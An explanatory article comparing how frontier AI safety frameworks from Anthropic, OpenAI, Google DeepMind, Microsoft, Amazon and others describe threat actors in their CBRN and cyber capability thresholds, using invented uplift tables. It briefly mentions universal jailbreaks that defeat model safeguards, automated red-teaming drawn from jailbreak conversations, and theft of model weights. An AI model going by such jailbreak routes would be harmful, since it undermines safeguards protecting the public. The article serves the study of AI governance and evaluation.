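# How Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and other AI developers describe threat actors in their safety frameworks

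## What the Seoul commitments asked for and what an actor phrase does

In a safety framework, an AI developer states which model capabilities it treats as severe risks and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. The first version of Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* came out in May 2024, four days before the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. These documents have different titles but are similar enough to compare.

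Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The developer describes each level in advance and tests every new model against it. If a model reaches the level, the developer adds protections, such as refusals or tighter security against theft of the model, or holds the model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at "High" needs safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" needs them during development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc if levels are not fixed early.

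The Forum also describes compute thresholds, which use the amount of computation used in training as a rough proxy for danger. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model has crossed one. A capability threshold for misuse is harder to check because it usually depends on what a person could do with the model.

That person is the threat actor: the individual, group or state that the developer assumes will misuse the model. The actor phrase is the wording that describes them. It appears either in the threshold itself or in a threat scenario, meaning a described path by which an actor using the model could cause a catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced models, finds three such paths most often: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.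 Many developers widen the first to CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Actor phrases matter most for weapons. Of the twelve frameworks METR compares, eight have one in the passages it reproduces on biological and other CBRN threats, among them Meta's "low and moderate skill actors" and Amazon's "non-subject matter expert". (These and the other short quotations below come from the editions METR reproduced in December 2025.)

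### How the actor moves the threshold

An invented threshold might read, "With the model's help, ___ succeeds at least half the time in making a known chemical weapon." This example assumes, unrealistically, that a developer could measure success rates for three kinds of people, first with no model and then with three models of increasing ability. "Anyone" here means a person with no relevant training. All the figures are made up.

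| | An expert | A graduate | Anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Model A | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 75% | 55% | 5% |
| Model C | 85% | 75% | 50% |

With "an expert" in the blank, all three models cross the threshold. With "a graduate", only B and C cross it. With "anyone", only C crosses it and requires the stronger safeguards, so the developer can release A and B under ordinary ones. "Anyone" is the most permissive of the three terms, because a model must be very capable before it can guide an untrained person through the whole task, though it may sound the most cautious because it includes the whole population.

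Most developers don't write thresholds about raw success, though. They write about uplift, which is how much better an actor does at a harmful task with the model than without it. For an actor *a*:

uplift(*a*) = P(success | *a*, with the model) − P(success | *a*, without the model)

The order changes if the threshold is based on uplift. Suppose a model must add at least 50 percentage points to the actor's success rate. Model B adds exactly 50 for the graduate and crosses the threshold. It adds only 45 for the expert, who started with more ability and had less room to gain, so Model C is the first to cross. Naming "an expert" therefore gives a later trigger than naming "a graduate". If the experts in the table had succeeded 60% of the time unaided, no model could have added more than 40 points, so none could ever have crossed the threshold.

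This is probably why several developers pair experts with a harder task. OpenAI and Microsoft both describe less skilled people making known weapons and experts making novel ones, which even experts have almost no ability to make without help. Developers also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, while Amazon uses other publicly available research and tools, so its baseline rises as public tools improve.

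The effect also appears in real evaluations, though less neatly than in the table. As METR recounts, OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models a "medium" risk because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. OpenAI later wrote that its deep research system, before mitigations, was close to being able to help novices create such threats, and its "High" level now describes help to novices. So a developer can require stronger safeguards for novices receiving help that it would tolerate for experts.

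### The parts of an actor phrase

"A graduate" was too vague for an evaluator who had to recruit test subjects, because it didn't specify the person's field, how much money they had, or whether they worked alone or with friends. A full actor phrase would specify several such details, but most real ones specify only one or two.

Developers specify the actor's skill or education more often than any other part of the phrase. Evaluators can use it to decide whom to recruit for an uplift trial, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. But skill words are relative, and companies use them differently. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, and Microsoft attaches "STEM education" to its *medium-skilled* actor. These descriptions are nearly the same, although the labels alone suggest quite different people.

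The anchor, a concrete example attached to a skill word, reveals the overlap. Microsoft uses another anchor when it follows "expert" with "PhD level education in related fields". Anchors have limits, since someone can hold a doctorate in a related field without the practical laboratory skill that a weapon would demand. Still, two evaluators given the same anchor are more likely to recruit similar people than two given only the word "expert".

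Resources cover money, equipment, computing power and time. Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold refers to "low to medium resourced actors" but gives no skill level, so it is unclear whether a poor expert and a rich amateur both count. In one of its cyber thresholds, Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, specified an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing, which an evaluator could come close to simulating.

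Group size matters because people can pool what they know. Five graduates from different fields may finish a task that none of them could finish alone, so a trial on single volunteers could understate what a group could do with the same model. Meta refers to "small cells", while many other phrases either don't specify group size or cover both individuals and groups.

Unlike the other parts of an actor phrase, intent, usually expressed by the word "malicious", has almost no bearing on whether a model crosses a threshold, because uplift trials measure how much the model helps volunteers who are not malicious. Intent matters later, when the developer decides whom the safeguards should stop. It also narrows the threshold, perhaps unintentionally, by excluding a careless researcher who causes an accident with the model's help.

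Some thresholds don't include a human actor. The OpenAI cyber thresholds quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describe attacks that the model automates. xAI bases its biology and chemistry limit on how often the model answers restricted questions.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The promises are in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary text of eight numbered paragraphs. In Paragraph II, each company undertakes to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to assess whether a model has breached them, and to monitor how close it is to doing so. The company must also explain how it chose the thresholds and give "specific examples of situations where the models or systems would pose intolerable risk". Later paragraphs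 cover what companies will do about these risks. The strongest promise is not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

None of the eight paragraphs asks a company to define a threat actor. The text does use the word "actors", but "trusted actors" are bodies such as home governments, which advise on the thresholds, and "external actors" are governments, academics, civil society and the public. Paragraph I comes closest to the subject. It includes a model's "foreseeable use and misuse" among the things a risk assessment should consider, without specifying who might misuse the model. The UK government's press release of the same day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), gave "misuse of technology by bad actors" as an example of a risk that the frameworks would measure, but this was the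 government's interpretation and the companies did not sign it.

The omission can be defended. The signatories came from several continents, built different kinds of model, and acknowledged in the text that the science was still developing and that their approaches might change with it. A definition of "novice" agreed in a hurry in May 2024 might have become outdated. Governments had also begun their own work. As the summit closed, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

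Two of the promises are nevertheless hard to keep without an actor phrase, at least where the danger is misuse. One is the promise of specific examples, since a misuse scenario is not very specific until the reader knows who is misusing the model. The other, in the definitions at the end of the text, is that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." In the table of invented models, an assessor who does not know which column to read cannot tell whether Model B has crossed the threshold.

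A company could avoid this by using a test score as its threshold, with no mention of people, because the same definitions allow thresholds based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors. The text also does not specify who should be able to make the assessment. If the company's own staff are enough, a vague actor phrase does little harm, because they can fill the gaps in an internal test plan. Outsiders have only the published words, and on that stricter reading the frameworks have done badly so far. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its word. The median framework scored about 18%, though that score covers whole frameworks, of which actor phrases are a small part.

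### Who signed and who has published

The sixteen companies that made the commitments in May 2024 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government added further names on 7 February 2025 (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), and METR counts four late joiners. Comparing the original sixteen with the names in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* indicates that the four were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and the chip maker NVIDIA.

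By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, ten from the original signatories and one each from Magic and NVIDIA. METR (2025) had already listed the same twelve in its March edition. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR's count excludes IBM's summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices.

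The table lists the frameworks in METR's order, which is also the order of publication for the first three. The other nine had all appeared by March 2025, and for these the last column gives the edition METR listed in December 2025, which the developer may have revised since.

| Developer | Framework | First published | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
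| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 |
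| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | By March 2025 | Revised edition, listed December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Listed December 2025 |

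Companies already on the list have kept publishing. METR's comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic replaced that with version 3.0 in February 2026 and revised the new version three times by May, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra came near the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

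It is less clear whether any of the missing signatories has since published a first framework. METR's comparison still gave the figure as twelve in November 2026, but its text dates from December 2025, so twelve is best read as a minimum.

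## The standard of comparison: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies that wrote frameworks after the Seoul summit could copy or depart from those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three developers have since revised their frameworks. The table compares the phrases for threat actors that METR recorded in December 2025 with those in Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

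| Developer | CBRN actors in 2025 | CBRN actors in 2026 | Cyber actors in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "basic technical backgrounds"; "moderately resourced state programs" (version 2.2, 14 May 2025) | "basic technical backgrounds"; "a well-resourced team" (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) | No cyber threshold in the policy |
| OpenAI | "novice" actors; "an expert" (Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025) | "novice actors"; "an expert" (Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026) | "small organizations" at Tier 2; none at Tier 3 |
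| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" (version 3.0, September 2025) | The same phrase, now at two levels (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) | None |

Four of the five CBRN phrases survived. Only Anthropic's "moderately resourced state programs" has gone.

### People with basic training

Anthropic was already using the phrase "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to define a threshold in October 2024. A model crosses the threshold when it can significantly help such people make or obtain a weapon and then deploy it.

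Anthropic's threshold still describes the same people, but it now covers fewer weapons. In 2025 it covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In version 3.0 (24 February 2026), Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and added that a chemical or biological weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that helped a graduate make enough of a chemical agent to harm a handful of people might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

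Anthropic's paraphrases have been looser than the policy. In a May 2025 report on ASL-3, its third level of protections, Anthropic described the threshold as help for people with "basic STEM backgrounds" in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. This version doesn't mention a degree, so someone who studied chemistry only at school could count. It also uses "or" where the policy uses "and", so a model that helped with production but not with deployment would cross the report's threshold but might not cross the policy's.

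Anthropic has explained its concern with these people only indirectly, in the changelog for version 2.2. It writes that the danger involves large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, which they are more likely to get through a universal jailbreak (a method of defeating a model's safeguards across many questions) than through theft. Many millions of people have technical degrees, so even a tiny malicious share would be a problem. Anthropic used the same reasoning to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers whom ASL-3 security must stop, since the few employees able to steal a model add little to this risk.

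Anthropic now calls this threshold CB-1 and the one for novel weapons CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it gave specific information that saved even experts substantial time. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't directly measure what a graduate could do, since an expert can spot a wrong answer that a graduate would follow.

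OpenAI similarly defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The threshold that uses this definition concerns meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, and is called "High" in the Preparedness Framework and Tier 2 in the newer document. OpenAI kept the definition the same in the newer document, except for removing the quotation marks around "novice".

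A civil engineer fits Anthropic's example of someone with an undergraduate STEM degree, but may not fit OpenAI's definition, which requires a "relevant" background. An evaluator could reasonably decide that civil engineering isn't relevant to growing a virus. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention degrees, so it more clearly includes a laboratory technician who never went to university.

OpenAI also says the help a novice receives would have to resemble direct conversation with subject matter experts, be difficult for a non-specialist to find on the open internet or in manuals, and allow successful troubleshooting. An evaluator could check some of this by reading the model's answers, without recruiting any novices.

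Like Anthropic, OpenAI leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of the thresholds that name an actor. It says it does so because a working nuclear weapon requires classified information, fissile material and specialised equipment, so the company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Google DeepMind's threshold still covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

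### Experts, states and well-funded teams

At their higher levels, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks move from known weapons to novel ones and from beginners to more capable people. OpenAI's definitions help to explain why these changes go together. In the passages that METR reproduces, "High" capabilities increase existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" ones create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A novice who makes a known weapon adds to an existing danger, but a new kind of weapon is more likely to come from an expert.

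OpenAI gives a reference point for the weapon but not for this expert. The weapon should be comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class used by the CDC, the US public health agency. OpenAI's lowest tier includes models that give experts minor uplift, so experts appear in both the lowest and top tiers, which differ in the difficulty of the task. A model can also reach the top tier without a human actor, by using laboratory equipment to complete the whole production of a regulated or novel biological threat.

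Anthropic has changed the threat actor in its higher-level threshold twice in 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains on its version-history page that it added "moderately resourced state programs" in March 2025 while clarifying which capabilities would require more than ASL-3 protections. The threshold assumed that these programmes already had relevant expert teams. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced them with "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)". The new phrase would cover a terrorist organisation with money and scientists, which the old one excluded.

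Anthropic introduced the current wording in version 3.3 (26 May 2026) and kept it in version 3.4. A model crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to novel weapons. Anthropic illustrates this with a well-resourced team that uses the model to design, test and deploy a new agent, and would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

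Footnotes anchor most of this comparison:

- The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top international programmes.
- The "small number" of specialists might be in the hundreds.
- "Otherwise" might mean a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapon must be able to cause events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

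The threshold thus describes both the team that misuses the model and the specialist the team lacks. Anthropic says it chose this wording to "better track the threat model of concern" and to describe a team that would be realistic for a threat actor.

Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. In the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company claims that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might disagree.

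The claim is easy to accept for one part of the change, where the new test is harder to meet. A model that made a team much more likely to succeed but couldn't replace a specialist would have counted as giving significant help under version 3.0, but it wouldn't meet the new test. In this respect, a model that didn't cross the old threshold wouldn't cross the new one either.

Other parts of the change may mean that past arguments no longer hold. Version 3.0 required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, whereas the current policy requires only comparable damage. A model that can't help cause something far worse than COVID-19 might still help cause something as bad. The team has also gone from moderately to well resourced, and a better-resourced team may need less help from the model. Past arguments would still hold if they rested on a general weakness in the model, such as poor scientific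 judgement, but "clarification" understates a change to the actor, the help and the harm.

Anthropic's current policy also uses descriptions of threat actors to set out what a developer should be able to argue. Anthropic used to list the controls for each safety level, but found the lists too rigid. At CB-1, the developer should now argue that neither using the model nor stealing it would make a catastrophe caused by "individual users and relatively small teams" much more likely. At CB-2, the safeguards should hold against "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors". These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at both levels.

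### Resources instead of education

Google DeepMind classifies threat actors by their resources. A model reaches the critical level for CBRN when it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said its critical levels identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. The April 2026 version added a lower, "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe. Both levels describe the actors in the same words and differ only in the harm.

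Google DeepMind doesn't directly explain why it chose resources over skill, but it uses the phrase to decide how well to protect the model. It argues that the actors who would gain the most CBRN uplift are unlikely to be good at stealing the model. It compares them with OC3, a class of attacker that the research institute RAND defined to cover cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Describing resources is more useful here than describing education, because money and staff affect whether a group can break into a company's servers, while a degree in biology doesn't help much with hacking.

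The argument is limited because a syndicate could steal the model and post it online, where people with few resources could use it. Google DeepMind recognises that a leak could be highly damaging, which may be why it recommends somewhat more security than its description of threat actors alone would justify. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, explains that the new standard for misuse risks adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government.

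There is also a case for including resources in the threshold itself, because a capable model offers every user the same knowledge, and the remaining difference between two users may be whether they can afford a laboratory. But some laboratory skill comes only from practice, and people with the same budget can differ greatly in that skill.

The next table applies the lower CBRN thresholds, read literally, to five invented people. "Yes" means that the person fits the actor phrase.

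| Person | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, Tier 2 | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology graduate with $5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civil engineer with $5,000 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Shopkeeper with no scientific training and $5,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Leading virologist with $5,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Biology graduate with $50 million | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions classify everyone the same way except the engineer. Google DeepMind's phrase doesn't distinguish the shopkeeper from the virologist, although a model that was useless to one might be valuable to the other. An evaluator would have to choose between them or test both. Google DeepMind may resolve this in the "reference scenarios" that its threshold mentions, but it doesn't describe the people in them. Education and resources are also harder to separate at Anthropic's higher level, where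 the example of a well-resourced team includes both millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates.

The three developers' assumptions about what the actor could do without the model are more similar. All three use a baseline from the past. OpenAI's is 2021, Anthropic's example for CB-2 is a world with the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's assumes no generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, a new model isn't assessed as less dangerous when a competitor releases a similar one. But Google DeepMind does consider competing models later, when it decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

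### Cyber thresholds

Phrases describing the threat actor are much rarer for cyberattacks than for weapons. None of the three developers explains why, but a likely reason is that a weapon maker has to carry out the model's instructions by hand, while a model with access to a computer can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so the person's skill matters less.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" but doesn't specify who receives the uplift. The accompanying rationale mentions well-resourced state actors, but only as actors who might want the model. Google DeepMind concludes that the benefits of stronger security probably don't justify the harm to innovation, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft. Its rationale for CBRN relied instead on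 the actor's limited abilities.

Omitting the actor makes some sense when the threshold depends on total harm, because a model could meet it by enabling thousands of amateurs to launch damaging attacks or one state to launch a devastating one. But an evaluator must then estimate who would use the model and how often, which is harder than testing whether it helps one specified kind of person.

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyber capabilities, so it describes no cyber threat actor. METR still listed cyber operations among the threats that version 2.2 of the policy covered, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports evaluations under the policy only for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. Anthropic tests cyber capabilities separately. In September 2026, it reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest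 overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum critique of an Anthropic system card, objects that this arrangement leaves cyber risk to the company's discretion. That is a fair criticism of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic limits to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It is less fair to the company as a whole, because Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published to meet a legal requirement, has a tiered system for evaluating cyber offence and other risks.

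Of the three companies, only OpenAI names a cyber actor in the documents listed in the opening table. It did so after the Preparedness Framework, in Tier 2 of its 2026 framework, which added that the model must provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing obstacles to larger cyber operations. A model can do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

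Under the new phrase, a model that made a large state agency slightly faster but did nothing for smaller groups would not reach Tier 2. But "small" describes only the organisation's size, and OpenAI gives no number. Six amateurs and a firm of forty elite hackers could both qualify, even though they would need very different amounts of help. It is also unclear whether one person counts as a small organisation, which matters more as automation reduces how many people an attack requires.

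Tier 3 again leaves out the actor. The model must either find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. In the second case someone still has to supply the goal, but almost anyone could do so.

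## Microsoft and Amazon: skill levels explained by education

Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon classify threat actors by skill, and they explain some of their skill terms with a level of education. Education's main advantage is that it is easy to check. An evaluator who needs people with undergraduate knowledge can ask for transcripts, and outside readers of the results can judge whether the people tested fit the threshold's description. Testing volunteers' skill at making weapons would be slow and sometimes dangerous.

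Amazon has used education to screen participants for an uplift study. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked more than 2,000 volunteers about their degrees and coursework and used the answers to decide who could take part.

The drawback is that a transcript misses self-taught chemists, who may be more dangerous than a graduate who has forgotten the subject.

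### Microsoft's weapons levels

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's newer document, has four risk levels. Microsoft can deploy a model at Low or Medium under its ordinary responsible AI programme, but a model at High or Critical needs further review and mitigations before deployment. For CBRN, the level depends on the actor's skill, whether the weapon is already known, and how much the model helps. The table groups Microsoft's wording by actor.

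| Actor | Known threat | Novel threat |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ("PhD level education in related fields") | Medium, for "some assistance" with development | High, for "meaningful uplift" in development and delivery; Critical, for "meaningful uplift" in developing a "highly dangerous" threat |
| Medium-skilled ("e.g., STEM education") | High, for "meaningful uplift" in development and delivery | No level given |
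| Low-skilled (no anchor) | Critical, if the model "significantly lowers the barriers" to development and delivery | No level given |

The definition of the Low level doesn't mention a threat actor. A model at this level either doesn't answer questions about CBRN attacks or answers with information that is already public.

For known threats, the rating is higher when the actor is less skilled, and for experts it is higher when the weapon is more difficult, much as in OpenAI's framework.

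The two empty cells probably don't matter. A model that could help an engineering student develop a novel weapon could almost certainly help an expert do so too, so it would already be rated High or Critical.

A more serious gap is that Microsoft gives no level for a model that helps an expert a great deal with a known weapon. "Some assistance" puts a model at Medium, and neither of the higher levels mentions experts and known threats together, so an evaluator could reasonably leave such a model at Medium. It would then need no extra safeguards, even if it doubled a trained chemist's chance of success. Microsoft could reply that the model would probably also help less qualified people, and so reach High on those grounds.

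The two anchors also differ in strength. "PhD level education in related fields" reads as a definition, while "STEM education" follows an "e.g." and is only an example. It could describe a school-leaver with good marks in physics or a professor of astronomy. Anthropic specifies an undergraduate degree and OpenAI requires a relevant background, but Microsoft specifies neither the level nor the subject. Two evaluators could both follow the table, one recruiting first-year engineering students and the other people with master's degrees in chemistry, and easily give the same model different ratings.

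Microsoft gives no example of a "low-skilled" actor, but by elimination the term probably means someone with no scientific education. The omission matters less than it seems to, because a model that helps untrained people make a known weapon will usually have helped people with STEM education first. Microsoft would therefore already have had to review the model and add mitigations at the High level.

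Microsoft's High level requires a model to help an expert both develop and deliver a novel threat, but its Critical level requires help only with development. A model that could help an expert design a highly dangerous new pathogen, but not release it, would therefore meet the definition of Critical but not High. Microsoft probably assumes that a model at Critical has already passed through High, though it would be safer to state this explicitly.

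### Microsoft's cyber levels

Microsoft uses similar skill words for cyberattacks but gives no educational examples.

| Level | Actor | What the model helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Gathering public information about cyber threats |
| Medium | "low-skilled" | Low-level phishing, spoofing or social engineering |
| High | "low-to-medium skilled" | "Highly disruptive or destructive" attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
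| Critical | "low-skilled" | Identifying and exploiting "major vulnerabilities" |
| Critical, by another route | "well-resourced and expert" | Novel and effective strategies against hardened targets |

Medium and High are easy to tell apart because the attacks are so different. At Medium, the model partly automates tasks such as choosing targets and planning for them, but doesn't carry out the attack. At High, someone could use the model to damage a power grid.

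High and Critical are harder to separate. If "low-to-medium skilled" means everyone from low-skilled to medium-skilled, a low-skilled attacker belongs to both levels. If it means people between the two, the levels are distinct and match the CBRN table, where Critical also involves less skilled people than High. The second reading is more sensible, but an evaluator would still have to distinguish a low-skilled attacker from a low-to-medium skilled one without an example of either.

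The tasks don't settle the question. Microsoft's examples for High include chains of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. The "major vulnerability" in the description of Critical could be much easier to exploit. Suppose a model helps a complete beginner break into a company's server through a serious, well-known flaw that the company hasn't patched. This fits the description of Critical, although the attack may disrupt very little. Suppose another model helps the same beginner find a new flaw and shut down a power station. This also fits Critical, so the two models would get the same rating despite the large difference in the harm they could enable.

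Microsoft may intend "major vulnerabilities" to cover only unknown flaws in important systems, and it keeps its thresholds qualitative so that they stay flexible. The overlap between the two levels affects security more than release, because both levels require review and mitigations before release, but Microsoft plans its strongest protections against theft only for models at the Critical level.

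The route to Critical that involves experts is clearer, because an evaluator could give the model to a professional hacking team and have them attack a well-defended system. This is also the only place in either table where Microsoft mentions resources, though it doesn't say how much money or how many people make an actor "well-resourced".

### What Microsoft changed in 2026

None of these actor phrases is new. Microsoft used identical wording for both CBRN and cyber thresholds in the February 2025 version. The changes are in the surrounding text:

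- Microsoft now tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation as well, but it is still working out how to evaluate them and has set no thresholds.
- It used to screen models that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, or that used more than 10^26 operations in pre-training. It now screens models covered by frontier AI laws, such as those in the EU, California and New York, along with some heavily fine-tuned ones.
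- It used to repeat its full capability assessment at least every six months. It now does so when a deployed model's risk profile materially changes.
- It has added a paragraph about risk models, which it prepares with outside experts' advice for each tracked capability.

Microsoft uses risk models to decide which scenarios, threat actors and technical bottlenecks to prioritise. Its evaluators may therefore work from much fuller descriptions of threat actors than "low-skilled". That should improve the tests, but it doesn't help outsiders, because Microsoft's framework doesn't include the risk models.

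Both versions also take the actor's resources into account. Before rating a model, testers try to draw out its full ability, for instance by fine-tuning it or connecting it to useful tools, a process called capability elicitation. Microsoft writes that the resources for it "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models", so testers with a small budget should estimate what an attacker with a larger one could achieve.

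For example, suppose a model completes 10% of a set of hacking tasks when testers spend $1,000 on elicitation, 20% when they spend $10,000 and 30% when they spend $100,000. Each tenfold increase in spending adds ten percentage points. If the attacker in the threat model has $1 million, the testers should assume the model would complete about 40% of the tasks, even though they never saw it do so.

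This is a sensible rule, since real attackers may have more time and money than a testing team with a release date to meet. But it only works if the trend continues and the testers know the attacker's budget. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because "well-resourced" doesn't specify a budget.

The rule is also hard to apply to low-skilled actors. A beginner who can't program is unlikely to fine-tune a model, but if the model's weights were public or stolen, they could download a version that a more skilled person had already modified. A careful tester would consider the skilled person's resources as well as the beginner's when deciding how much elicitation to do.

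### Looking for the levels in Microsoft's model reports

Microsoft says in its framework that it will publish each model's risk classification, while taking care not to reveal hazardous information. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (July 2026) doesn't give the model's risk level under the framework, although this is the company's first model built specifically for cyber work. The card warns that finding vulnerabilities is dangerous "in the hands of cybercriminals", but doesn't describe how skilled they are.

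Microsoft tested the model extensively. It used benchmarks as leading indicators of cyber capability, ran automated attacks that drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations, and had its own security experts try the model in realistic work. An independent tester then found no "critical-severity" problems. That term rates the severity of the tester's findings and is separate from the framework's Critical level.

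Some of the scores are relevant to the thresholds. The model scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a benchmark for writing exploits, which suggests that it would give an attacker limited help on its own. But customers use it inside MDASH, a Microsoft system that combines several models and scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a benchmark for analysing real vulnerabilities. Neither score shows how much a low-skilled person would gain.

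The missing classification may have a good reason. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a fine-tuned version of a coding model, and the framework covers fine-tuned models only if they fall under frontier AI laws or the fine-tuning used more than a third of the base model's computing power. Microsoft also gives only approved customers access to the model. But readers of the card can't tell whether Microsoft considered the model out of scope or rated it and left out the result.

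Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* includes a chart that compares the reasoning model's safety and helpfulness with those of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 across categories of harm. The chart helps readers judge how the model handles unsafe requests, but it doesn't show where a model would fall in either of Microsoft's tables.

### Amazon's two actors

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025) sets one threshold for each risk. Amazon promised to review it at least once a year, but its papers from January and July 2026 still cite the 2025 edition, so the wording is probably current.

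A model crosses the CBRN threshold if it can give "expert-level, interactive instruction" and enough uplift to enable "a non-subject matter expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". The uplift must go beyond what other public research or tools provide.

Amazon defines this actor by the expertise they lack. This makes some sense, because the danger is that the model will supply that expertise. It also avoids drawing an arbitrary line at a particular degree, so the definition covers a nurse, a farmer and a computer scientist without anyone having to rank their qualifications.

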